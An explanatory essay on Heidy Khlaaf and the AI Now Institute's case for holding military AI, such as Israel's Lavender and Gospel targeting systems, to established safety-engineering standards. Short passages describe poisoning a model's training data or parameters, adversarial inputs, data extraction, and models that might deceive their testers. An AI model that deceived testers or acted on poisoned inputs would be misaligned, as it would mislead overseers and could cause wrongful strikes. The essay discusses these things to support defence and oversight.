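# Heidy Khlaaf's "Safety and War" and the case for holding military AI to established safety standards

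## What is "Safety and War", and what does it argue?

"Safety and War: Safety and Security Assurance of Military AI Systems" is a post of a little over a thousand words that the AI Now Institute, a US policy research nonprofit, published in 2024. It announces a programme of research into whether armed forces could ever use AI systems safely, and under what conditions. The post raises concerns, outlines an argument and lists four questions for later work, but contains no tests or original data. It ends by supporting a moratorium on military AI until someone can supply evidence that it can be used safely.

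The argument comes from safety engineering, which deals with safety-critical systems, such as aircraft and nuclear plants, whose failure can kill or injure people or destroy vital assets. Engineers in these fields must produce evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, a process called safety assurance. AI Now objects that military AI has been introduced without it, and that people who discuss AI safety have mostly ignored the gap. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, also remarked in GZERO Media's *AI and war* in May 2024 on how little of governments' new interest in AI safety extended to military uses, and called for binding rules.

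Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, is the main author of the work that followed, and her career helps explain its approach. According to the AI Now Institute's biography of her, she took a doctorate in formal verification (the mathematical proof that software meets its specification) and led safety audits of systems ranging from drones to large nuclear power plants. Those audits followed standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics in industry, and DO-178C, which covers aircraft software. AI Now's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money* recounts that she was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, when the company was working out how to assess the risks of its coding tool Codex. She joined AI Now in 2024, according to *AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*, Oeko-Institut's profile of her.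 Two longer papers followed the post, in October 2024 and April 2025. In July 2026, AI Now released *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual project with the monitoring group Airwars on how AI is changing the conduct of war.

### The Gospel and Lavender

The post's main examples are the Gospel and Lavender, two Israeli decision-support systems. Such software gives people recommendations, such as possible targets, and leaves the formal decision to them. According to Common Dreams, the Gospel marks buildings and other structures, while Lavender marks people.

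In November 2023, about eight weeks into the war in Gaza, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew). For the article, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, the reporter Yuval Abraham spoke with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They described a system that generates targets almost automatically, far faster than was previously possible. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said the army had gone from producing 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 in a single day.

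*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in April 2024, relied on testimony from six intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, the Lavender system scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and in the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers told Abraham that the army treated its output "as if it were a human decision". They knew that it was wrong in about 10% of cases, but spent only about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

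Ynet, an Israeli news site, reported that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found them 90% accurate, which led the army to approve the system for extensive use. If that rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, it marked about 3,700 of them wrongly.

The Israeli military disputes the central claim. Its statement, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), denied that it uses AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that this did not produce a list of people eligible to attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, with a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each one. A few days later, a military spokesman, Nadav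 Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender to analyse information about alleged Hamas targets, UPI (2024) reported. Both sides therefore agree that analysts use Lavender when they look for targets, but they disagree about how much checking came afterwards.

Outsiders cannot settle that. Abraham's sources are unnamed, and Fortune noted that it could not verify their account. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, has the same limit, since a full check would need access to the systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) nevertheless gives the critics some support. The organisation found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza, including Lavender and the Gospel, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

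AI Now's post goes further, saying the two systems "facilitated the massacres of civilians". The original reporting gives a more complicated account of the causes. Abraham's sources also described commanders who had widened the range of permitted targets and loosened the limits on expected civilian deaths, often knowing roughly how many people a strike would kill. A safety engineer can establish how often a tool picks out the wrong person, but no audit of the tool would have changed how many bystander deaths a commander was willing to accept.

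### Three complaints

AI Now first complains that claims about what military AI can do go unchallenged because courts, legislatures and rule-making bodies lack the expertise to question them. The post gives the example of Israeli start-ups looking to export AI weapons as "battle-tested" and more precise because they were used in Gaza. A product is "battle-tested" if somebody has used it in a battle, regardless of how often it found the right target. "Unchallenged" is too strong for Lavender, which journalists and human rights groups have challenged loudly. But neither group can compel an army to hand over its test results, and the bodies that might be able to would need people who can understand them.

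AI Now also objects that developers and their customers cite general test scores in support of particular systems. Many of these tests concern foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, that can be adapted to many tasks. Developers typically report what such a model can do in general, for instance how well it writes code or answers exam questions. These scores have little bearing on how often a targeting tool built on the model would mistake a civilian for a fighter when working from patchy surveillance data. Because no law sets how much risk is acceptable, the organisations that want to deploy a system decide that for themselves. Companies also keep secret how they built the system, and militaries classify how they use it.

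Lavender supports part of this complaint. According to Ynet, the military sampled the tool's output, judged 90% to be good enough and went ahead, and the public learned of the figure only because officers talked. The rest of the complaint doesn't fit well, because Lavender appears to be a purpose-built predictor that military intelligence checked for itself, so general-purpose benchmarks and company trade secrets have little relevance. The post's concerns about foundation models were mostly about other systems and future developments.

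Khlaaf made that side of the argument more forcefully in March 2026, warning that armed forces were beginning to treat language models as a valid technology for choosing targets, although these models fabricate outputs and are often right only about half the time. But that is a general accuracy figure, which by the post's own standard cannot show whether a model is fit for a particular job.

AI Now's last complaint is that developers and militaries dismiss known failures by pointing to abilities that AI systems are expected to gain within a few years, and use those expectations to justify deploying risky systems now. The post doesn't name any official or company that has reasoned this way, so the reader has to take the pattern on trust. The objection is still logically sound, because even a forecast that comes true is no evidence about the version an analyst is using today.

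AI Now ties this to security. An AI system depends on a long supply chain of training data, model parameters and outside software, and an attacker could compromise any part of it. Someone who altered the data or the parameters could push a system towards imprecise or unlawful targeting without its operators knowing. The post also mentions "emergent" behaviour, using the word in its older engineering sense for outcomes that nobody anticipated because the system was so complex, not to suggest that a machine is becoming conscious.

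### Why fitness depends on the use

All three complaints rest on the principle that assessors can only judge a system against a specific use. AI Now asks whether military AI is "fit for use", meaning whether it meets defined measures and thresholds. Nobody can define those without first saying what the system is for. Assessors in safety-critical and defence work therefore start from the claim that a system will do a particular job under particular conditions, then look for evidence for or against it.

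The dispute over Lavender shows why this matters. The military describes it as a database that helps analysts find leads, each of which they then examine independently. A tool that is wrong one time in ten might be acceptable in that role. If the analysts caught nine mistakes out of ten, about 370 of some 3,700 people wrongly marked would remain, and an assessor would want to know a great deal about how the analysts work. The officers describe a reviewer who has 20 seconds and checks little beyond the target's sex, in which case nearly all of the 3,700 could get through. The software and its error rate are the same in both accounts, so the 90% figure alone is not enough to judge whether Lavender was fit for use.

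AI Now's objection that evaluations are too narrow is consistent with its demand that they be more specific. A benchmark can cover only a small slice of behaviour, such as answering exam questions, without being specific to any use. The institute wants tests that cover everything that could go wrong in one definite use. It also thinks that international efforts, such as those at the United Nations, need the same approach if their broad goals are to become rules for licensing weapons or controlling exports.

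### From missing evidence to a moratorium

AI Now leaves four questions open for its later work:

- Can anyone validate an AI system, against a clear statement of its intended use, to the level of assurance that safety-critical settings require?
- Can independent assessors verify these systems while nobody has specified the uses or agreed the risk thresholds, or do corporate secrecy and the opacity of large models rule that out?
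- Is it possible to secure AI systems against attack, given the new weaknesses they bring with them?
- Does the spread of foundation models stop export and import controls from protecting sensitive military data?

The fourth arises because a military product may use the same model that a company sells to everyone, and export controls work best on things that are recognisably military.

The institute concludes that, for many of these questions, no evidence currently supports the claims that would need to be true. It calls this "strong evidence in support of a moratorium" on military uses of AI until rigorously gathered evidence provides sufficient assurance.

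Taken literally, that step does not follow, because a lack of evidence that a system is safe is not evidence that it is dangerous. Someone who thinks commanders may use whatever tools they judge useful could accept all of AI Now's complaints and ask only for more testing. The argument for a moratorium also needs the premise that a military must show that a system that can kill is acceptably safe before deploying it.

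AI Now never states this premise in the post, but the appeal to safety engineering implies it, because licensed industries work this way. A manufacturer cannot put a new airliner into service just because nobody has proved it will crash. Khlaaf came closer to stating the premise in a September 2026 opinion piece for *Nature*. According to the summary on the AI Now Institute's website, the piece argues that high-risk industries from aviation to banking face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, and that AI companies should too.

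It is harder to say whether the rule carries over to war. There is some precedent in defence, since *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) traces the risk thresholds now used for both safety-critical and defence systems to the nuclear risk analyses of the Cold War. But war differs from civil aviation. When a regulator holds back a new airliner, passengers still have the old one, which is already very safe, whereas an army that holds back a targeting tool keeps choosing targets by other means, which may be worse, and its enemy may not hold back. RUSI's analysis allows that machine learning could in theory help analysts decide much more accurately. If it does, a moratorium would lead to more deaths. But that claim about performance itself needs evidence, and the armies that use these tools hold most of the data that could support it. The comparison with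 human analysts is therefore a good reason to ask for the evidence rather than waive the requirement for it.

AI Now can observe only that militaries have published no evaluations of these systems. Militaries may hold evidence that they keep secret, and the reported sampling of Lavender suggests that at least one check took place. The deployer can bear the burden of proof without publishing its evidence, as long as someone independent, with the necessary clearance, can examine that evidence and refuse permission to deploy.

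The moratorium is also broader than the argument for it. "Military uses of AI" includes software that forecasts demand for spare parts as well as software that proposes people to bomb, and AI Now insists that an assessor must judge each use separately. Judged that way, the argument supports banning only the uses where a failure could kill, with an independent body lifting the ban one use at a time as the evidence comes in.

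## What would established safety standards demand of a military AI system?

A military AI tool might combine phone records, drone footage and intercepted calls to score how likely people are to be fighters, then recommend targets to an officer, who approves or rejects each one. Two existing defence rules, though written for other equipment, show what engineers would have to do before an army could use such a tool.

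The main US standard is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists an amended version from September 2023 as current. The standard's eight steps run from planning the safety work to managing the remaining risk until the system leaves service. It binds a contractor only if the contract requires it. The British rule, the Military Aviation Authority's *Air System Safety Cases*, covers registered military aircraft. It does not apply to a targeting tool, but an engineer could use its method for one.

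### Defining the job and finding the hazards

The work begins by describing the system's use and environment. Under the British rule, a safety case holds only for a clearly defined context, so if two organisations fly the same aircraft for different purposes, each needs its own safety case. For the targeting tool, the description would cover whom it looks for, what data it uses and in which languages, how many names an officer receives in a day and how long the officer has for each. Khlaaf and West compare this to aviation, where a regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than vehicles in general.

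Engineers then use several established methods to look for hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to an accident. In a hazard and operability study, a team asks what would happen if each part of a process deviated from the plan. In failure modes and effects analysis, the team lists the ways each component could fail and traces the consequences. Fault tree analysis works backwards from a bad outcome to its possible causes.

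Here the bad outcome is that an officer approves a strike on a civilian. For that to happen, the tool must mark a civilian and the officer must miss the mistake. The tool might mark a civilian because software mistranslated a call or a phone changed hands. The officer might miss the mistake because the screen shows a score without the evidence behind it, or because 60 other names are waiting. Khlaaf and West cite a real hazard that such an exercise ought to catch. An Israeli algorithm estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had none.

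Errors also accumulate when one system feeds another. If translation, identification and location are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time.

Once engineers know the hazards, they try to remove or reduce them. The Department of Defense ranks the remedies by how well they work. The best is a design that removes the hazard, then a design that makes it less likely or less severe, then devices that interrupt an accident, then warnings. Procedures and training come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone where an accident could kill. The usual safeguard for military AI, instructing an officer to check every recommendation, belongs to this last category. A stronger safeguard would be software that withholds a person's name until two independent sources support targeting them.

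### Deciding how much risk to accept

The Department of Defense rates a hazard by combining the severity of the possible accident with its probability. An accident is "catastrophic" if it could kill or permanently and totally disable someone, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. "Critical" accidents could cause permanent partial disability, injuries that hospitalize at least three people, reversible but significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million. "Marginal" accidents could cause someone to miss at least a day of work, do moderate and reversible environmental damage, or cost at least $100,000, and "negligible" ones would do less harm. Probability runs from "frequent", meaning likely to occur often in the life of an item, to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million.

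| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Killing the wrong person is rated catastrophic, so the risk from our tool could never be rated lower than medium unless engineers eliminated the hazard. The department adds that no amount of doctrine, training or warning counts as elimination. The scale's highest category starts at one death, so a mistake that kills one person gets the same severity rating as one that kills a hundred.

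A programme may field a system whatever its risk rating. If the risk is high, the appropriate authority must accept it in writing and a representative of the users must agree. That representative acts for the forces that will operate the system, and nobody in the process represents the civilians who live near a target.

Khlaaf and West take their account of who should decide what risk is acceptable from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. In Starr's view, experts can estimate how many people a technology will kill, but society has to decide how many deaths its benefits are worth. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society or individual is willing to bear. It determines the risk threshold, above which somebody must act and below which the risk may be accepted. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about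 100 deaths a year per million people, which was similar to the risks of everyday life.

Starr also noticed that people can add up harm in different ways. Disabling 365 people for a day each comes to the same total as disabling one person for a year, but the second is worse to someone who cares about how much each individual suffers. In Starr's view, autocracies and armies give too much weight to the total, while democracies consider both the total and the individual. He also thought that leaving the final decision to technical experts was a mark of an autocratic society.

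Khlaaf and West conclude that democratic bodies, not the people who build military AI, should set its thresholds. This division is reasonable, but the defence standard they want to preserve follows it only loosely, since officials inside the department accept the risk. Starr's reasoning also fits a power station better than a weapon, because the people who live with a reactor's risks mostly get its electricity too. A country that sets the threshold for a targeting tool may be deciding how many of another country's civilians can die by mistake. Khlaaf and West recognise that governments must settle "to whom safety is afforded", but do not propose an answer.

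### From a threshold to a number of trials

Suppose a government does set a threshold. Our tool puts forward 10,000 people a year, of whom 1,000 are really civilians, and the government decides that the checks may let through no more than one of those civilians. The checks must then fail for at most 0.1% of the civilians put forward. Engineers call this limit a safety requirement, and they derive it from the threshold regardless of how well the tool currently performs.

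Industry has a scale for such requirements, the safety integrity level (SIL), which measures how often a safety function, such as a valve that shuts when pressure gets too high, fails when needed. Khlaaf and West give the four levels as an example of a threshold. The last column below adds how many failure-free trials testers would need to be 95% confident that the function at least reaches each level.

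| Level | Failures when called on | Risk reduced by a factor of | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 29,956 |

If a check fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The trial numbers are set to keep that chance to no more than 5%, so *n* must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), which is roughly 3/*p*. Testers need more trials if one fails. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, for instance, they need 299 trials with no failures or 473 with one.

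The SIL failure rates in this table apply to the check that is supposed to catch a classifier's mistakes, so Lavender's reported error rate of about 10% can't be looked up there. Our invented tool is also wrong about 10% of the people it marks. If it screened a million people to find them, it wrongly marked only about 0.1% of the civilians it screened, and a salesman could truthfully quote either number. An officer who catches nine out of ten wrongly marked civilians has a failure rate of 10% and lets 100 of them through in a year, a hundred times as many as the government allowed.

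To show that the checks meet the requirement, testers would need 2,995 cases in which the tool had marked someone they knew to be a civilian. The officer, without knowing this, would have to catch every one. An army could assemble that many cases from old recordings, though finding out who was a civilian might be the hardest part.

This test is a form of verification, which checks a system against its specification. Validation checks whether the system does its intended job in the conditions where people will use it. The tool could pass verification but fail validation if the specification assumed five minutes for each name and the unit in the field had 20 seconds. Defence engineers refer to testing, evaluation, verification and validation together as TEVV. Khlaaf and West describe a sequence of tests that moves from war games and simulation to live operations, and continues once the system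 is in service.

The Department of Defense decides how much scrutiny software needs by how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. It does not rely on failure rates alone, because it considers them very difficult to estimate for software. If an accident could kill someone and the software acts on its own, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. They may skip the code analysis if the software only informs a critical decision and there are several independent safeguards. A strict assessor would put our tool in the more demanding group, because one hurried officer does not count as several independent safeguards.

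That scrutiny works less well on AI. Engineers can read conventional code and see which rule produced a result, but a neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers. Because inspecting those numbers reveals less, more of the case for safety has to come from testing. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a guidance notice for aircraft safety, warns that AI differs from ordinary software, especially in its detailed requirements and how engineers verify them. It recommends surrounding the AI with conventional software that limits what the whole system can do.

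### Why war makes test results unreliable

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand cases from one city in one month share a dialect, a phone network and a pattern of daily life, so they may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent cases. Conditions also change quickly in a war. Families flee and share phones, and fighters change their habits once they learn what gives them away. Accuracy may drop by an unknown amount when conditions change, and Khlaaf and West's argument needs only that claim. They make a stronger one, that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, which is too absolute.

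Random trials, however many there are, cannot measure how often a military AI system will fail under attack. A valve with a flaw that shows up once in 10,000 uses will fail about that often, because nobody is trying to trigger the flaw. But an opponent who discovers a similar weakness in a targeting tool can trigger it every time. Testers therefore need to search for weaknesses deliberately, and designers need to limit the damage from those that nobody finds.

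Updating a model also creates a problem, because the new version may get cases wrong that the old one got right, and the 2,995 successful trials apply only to the old one. The Military Aviation Authority therefore recommends that early uses of machine learning keep the model fixed after training. It expects systems that adjust themselves during use to be very hard to certify. Engineers could carry some results over if they could show what the update had left unchanged, but this is difficult with a large neural network. The cautious assumption is that the count of successful trials must restart from zero.

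### The safety case and what happens after deployment

All this evidence goes into a safety case, a term that Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of redefining. A traditional safety case consists of a claim, an argument and supporting evidence. The claim for our tool might be that version 3, used by trained officers of one unit in one region on no more than 30 names a day, lets through at most one civilian a year. The argument explains why the test results, the hazard analysis and the officers' training together justify that claim. The Military Aviation Authority gives the argument priority, reasoning that evidence means little until somebody explains what it proves.

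People who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that they are right. Khlaaf and West reply that engineers already counter this by writing down "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and then trying to answer them. One defeater for our tool would be that the officers knew they were in a test and took more care than usual.

Armed forces have not always handled safety cases well. In *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019), the Military Aviation Authority admitted that people had used the term so inconsistently that safety management could become confused and ineffective. In a related notice, the Authority recalled that the Nimrod Review, an inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, had criticised the Ministry of Defence's safety cases for their length and language, and for involving the equipment's operators too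 little. An army could likewise produce a long safety case for a targeting tool and learn very little from it.

Safety work continues once the system is in use. Under the British rule, the person responsible for operating an aircraft reviews its safety case at least once a year, and after an accident, a significant design change or a change in how the force uses the aircraft. US programmes must have a risk accepted again if field reports show that it is higher than they thought. Both requirements depend on finding out about accidents. An airliner crash is obvious, but an army that kills a civilian by mistake may record the person as a fighter and never learn otherwise, which makes the system appear safer than it is.

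### Should human performance be the yardstick?

Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as the threshold for military AI. They note that earlier risk analysts seldom had to consider this threshold because people could not do the work of the systems under study. AI often does replace human work, and some people now want to accept it once it performs as well as the average person. Khlaaf and West object that safety is about the harm a system causes while doing its job, not how well it does the job. They add that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, and that misleading comparisons with human drivers have already helped excuse unreliable self-driving cars.

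The opposing view is that the tool should be judged against what happens without it. If analysts pick the wrong person 20% of the time when working alone and 10% of the time with the tool, rejecting the tool for missing a 0.1% threshold would kill more civilians, provided the number of strikes stayed the same. The Military Aviation Authority's guidance gives this view some support. Under the guidance, developers who replace an existing approach with AI, including human decision-making, should consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, showing that the new system is at least equivalent overall may be enough.

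Khlaaf and West are right that an average error rate can hide important differences between human and software errors. A tired analyst makes one mistake, while a software flaw can repeat in every similar case. But that is a reason to compare the whole pattern of harm, including how many strikes each process leads to. Analysts who propose 50 targets a year and get 10% wrong make five mistakes a year. A tool that proposes 100 a day with half that error rate makes five mistakes a day.

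Under the authority's condition, matching the old process is enough only if someone has judged that process acceptable. An army should therefore have to show that a tool does no worse than the analysts it assists, and someone must still decide separately how many mistakes are tolerable.

### What "safety" means for a weapon

A targeting tool that helps to kill an enemy fighter has worked as intended, and the Department of Defense allows for this by defining an accident, or "mishap", as unintentional harm. A strike on a wrongly identified civilian fits that definition. Bystander deaths are a harder case. If a commander expects a strike to kill five of the target's neighbours and orders it anyway, their deaths are not an accident, even if he would have preferred them to live.

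The 2023 amendment to the US standard partly addresses civilian harm. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), it added a definition of civilian harm and listed reducing that harm among the requirements that programmes may need to write into a system's specification. The features suggested in the plan behind the amendment, such as a way to abort a weapon after launch, suit missiles better than software that proposes targets. None of the changes Hales lists alters the severity categories or the risk table.

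International humanitarian law (IHL) requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions, and refrain from attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties apply to every attack, whereas a safety threshold applies to many uses taken together, so a tool could stay within its limit all year and still contribute to an unlawful strike. A strike that kills a civilian through an honest mistake can also be lawful if the commander took feasible precautions.

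International humanitarian law sets no permitted error rate, so engineers can derive requirements from it but not an error threshold. The officer deciding on a strike needs to see why the tool identified a person as a fighter, to know who else is likely to be in the building, and to have enough time and authority to say no. Testers can check all of that, but they cannot test in advance whether the expected harm will be excessive. A commander has to judge that for each strike, because it depends on how much the target matters that day.

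## What does Khlaaf say is wrong with how armed forces adopt AI?

In her two longer papers, Khlaaf argues that armed forces skip much of this work when they adopt AI. She says they accept tests of a model's general abilities in place of tests for a particular job, build on commercial products whose origins nobody can fully trace, and connect unreliable tools, which lets one tool's mistakes carry over into the next. Neither paper reports new experiments, so each criticism depends on the strength of the cases cited for it.

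### General tests and "safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and West use the term "safety revisionism" for keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing what the words mean. Engineers focus on the harm a system does while performing its intended task. People in AI more often use "safety" to refer to alignment, which is whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, or to dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. A translation model could do well on both measures and still mistranslate a harmless phone call as a threat.

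The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In computer security, it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. AI companies use it to mean probing a model until it produces something harmful, then adjusting its safeguards. Khlaaf and West worry that an officer who has to sign off on a risk will hear these terms and assume that the supplier has done the work they originally described.

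Khlaaf and West's comparison with aircraft certification understates the role of general tests in aviation, because regulators also certify engines and propellers separately from the aircraft that will carry them. A general evaluation could likewise rule out a model that reads Arabic badly before anyone builds a targeting tool on it. But an aircraft's maker must still show that the whole aircraft is safe with its engines installed, and Khlaaf and West complain that military AI lacks this second step.

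The paper's main evidence is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created in August 2023 to work on generative AI. According to the paper, the task force was meant to produce a framework for evaluating foundation models, but it settled for capability evaluations and was then replaced by an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell devoted to fast experiments with users. The Pentagon's founding announcement described a broader job that included using generative AI across the department, so the move to rapid experiments was less of a reversal than the paper implies.

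Khlaaf and West also say that the cell had released few details of how it would test systems. This lack of public evidence does not mean that testing was lacking, and the Pentagon had not withdrawn its system safety standard.

A newer policy supports their concern better. According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy indicates that military exercises without AI will face a review by officials responsible for programme costs. Such a rule encourages commanders to use AI before anyone has shown that it helps.

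### The dispute over safety cases

A traditional safety case shows that a system meets a threshold society has already set. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reversed this order by using a safety case to set the target for a model's safeguards.

Khlaaf and West also criticise Anthropic's "affirmative case", in which the company would argue that its models do not try, on their own, to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. The claim contains no failure rate, and they say its key terms are too vague to test.

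In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues defend adapting safety cases to advanced AI. They describe four arguments a developer could make: that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Khlaaf and West reject leaving AI advisers to decide which risks are acceptable.

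The lack of a failure rate is easier to defend, because random trials reveal little about a model that might deceive its testers, just as they reveal little about a system under attack. But this defence concerns only deception, and even good evidence that a model will not deceive its developers is no evidence that it can tell a civilian from a fighter.

Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, several of them safety engineers at the University of York, stay closer to tradition in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). They want a safety case to cover the whole system in its context, whether it contains a narrow tool or a general-purpose model. Khlaaf and West acknowledge the attempt to make such arguments easier to verify, but object that the paper includes no concrete risk thresholds. This objection is strange because Khlaaf and West also insist that society, not technical experts, should set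 the thresholds.

Google DeepMind had revised its framework before Khlaaf and West's paper appeared. In the February 2025 version, a safety case is an argument that the company has reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level, and a company body must approve the case before general release. This largely answers the complaint about order, but the company still decides what is acceptable. Anthropic has also changed its policy. When Khlaaf appeared on the news programme Democracy Now! for the AI Now Institute in 2026, the presenter said Anthropic had announced it was abandoning its core safety promise.

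### Commercial models in military systems

Governments that worry about dangerous AI have mostly asked whether it could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that this focus neglects the AI that armed forces already use for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). A 2023 US executive order, for example, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Almost no model had reached that limit when the paper appeared, and developers would not have had to report a smaller model even if it helped choose targets.

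Khlaaf argues that using a commercial model gives an enemy new ways to attack a military system. An attacker could craft inputs that cause the model to make mistakes, plant misleading material on web pages that developers will collect for training, or recover private training data by studying the model's outputs. If an army adapts a model that anyone can buy, its enemies can also practise their attacks on the public version.

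These problems are harder to fix because AI models lack traceability. Makers of military and safety-critical systems normally document every part and every change so that they can find the source of a fault, but no developer can do this fully for a model trained on much of the web. Workers the public never sees also label the data and rate the model's answers. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that debates about human control focus on the person who approves a strike and overlook these workers, any of whom could alter the model's behaviour through malice or carelessness.

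Some of the personal data that companies gather for advertising and search ends up in training data, and Khlaaf and colleagues also fear that a military could use the resulting model to identify and track people. This is plausible, but none of their examples shows an army finding a target through personal data that a foundation model had learned in training. They cite the Gospel and Lavender as precedents, but acknowledge that neither is a foundation model. An army can also buy personal data directly from brokers, so Khlaaf and colleagues would need to show how much a model adds.

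They suggest that governments may have to keep military AI and personal data separate from commercial models. They also want mandatory traceability, limits on the personal data that developers can use, and a study of whether armies could build models without commercial sources. Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, similarly advised against using commercial models in operations because of their "inherent security vulnerabilities".

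Running a commercial model on a closed military network makes it harder for outsiders to query the model but does not remove flaws from its training. An army could train its own model on data it trusts, but it would have far less text to use, so the model would probably be worse at tasks such as reading intercepted messages. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a military-only model would still make mistakes and could leak its training data.

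### How errors add up

Khlaaf and West's third criticism is that errors compound when several imperfect tools work in sequence. Suppose software translates a message, identifies the sender, scores them as a threat, locates them and recognises them on a drone's camera. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right 59% of the time (0.9^5). Other assumptions change the result considerably.

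| Assumption | Cases in which all five steps are right |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and nobody checks | 59% |
| Errors are independent and people correct half of them at each step | 77% |
| Errors always fall on the same cases | 90% |
| Errors never fall on the same case | 50% |

A single check at the end can also help. If errors are independent, 41 cases in 100 contain a mistake. An officer who catches nine out of ten of those lets about four through, while one who catches one in ten lets 37 through. Some of the missed mistakes would not lead to a wrong strike because they make no difference to the decision.

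When errors fall on the same cases, the figure for the whole chain improves, but corroboration becomes less valuable. If three independent pieces of evidence are each misleading 10% of the time, all three will mislead an officer in one case in a thousand. If all three depend on the same faulty translation, that could rise to one case in ten.

*Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, by the AI Now Institute and Airwars, illustrates this with a story. An army monitoring a disused community centre intercepts a text from a phone that has entered the area. Software translates part of the message as "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The software links the phone to Christo, a 30-year-old man, and scores him seven out of ten, just enough to classify him as an enemy fighter. The analyst has three minutes to review his social media posts, contacts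 and movements, skips some of the evidence and confirms the rating. A drone's software then identifies men loading crates at the centre, and the analyst recommends a strike.

The story is fictional, though its makers say that advanced militaries use the technology in it, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. It explains how mistakes could spread, but does not measure how often they do. On Democracy Now!, Khlaaf gave a real example of the first step going wrong, citing an Associated Press investigation. A language model translating intercepted Arabic for the Israeli military confused "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target list, though somebody caught the error.

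A tool can also do its own step correctly and still contribute to a mistake. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts how image-recognition software from the Pentagon's Project Maven spotted a vehicle that people had missed during the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Somebody still had to work out who was in it. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor says they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

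The value of a human check depends on the time available for it. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes an exercise with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for bringing Maven's data together for commanders. Twenty soldiers using it handled a targeting workload that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A later objective was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, though not every tactical decision involves approving a strike.

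### How capable are the tools?

Khlaaf's argument depends on how often each step fails, but her figures are hard to use. In March 2026 she said language models are often right only about half the time. On Democracy Now! she put the "baseline accuracy and reliability" of AI in warfare at 30 to 60% and compared using such tools to indiscriminate targeting. She didn't name a task or a study for that range.

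The second range resembles figures that Bloomberg reported in 2024 for Maven's image recognition. The software correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers, and its accuracy fell to around 30% in snow. If that is where the range comes from, it describes an older image-recognition system, not language models. Neither of Khlaaf's figures can be used in the calculation above, because an error rate for recognising tanks is not an error rate for translating messages or identifying civilians.

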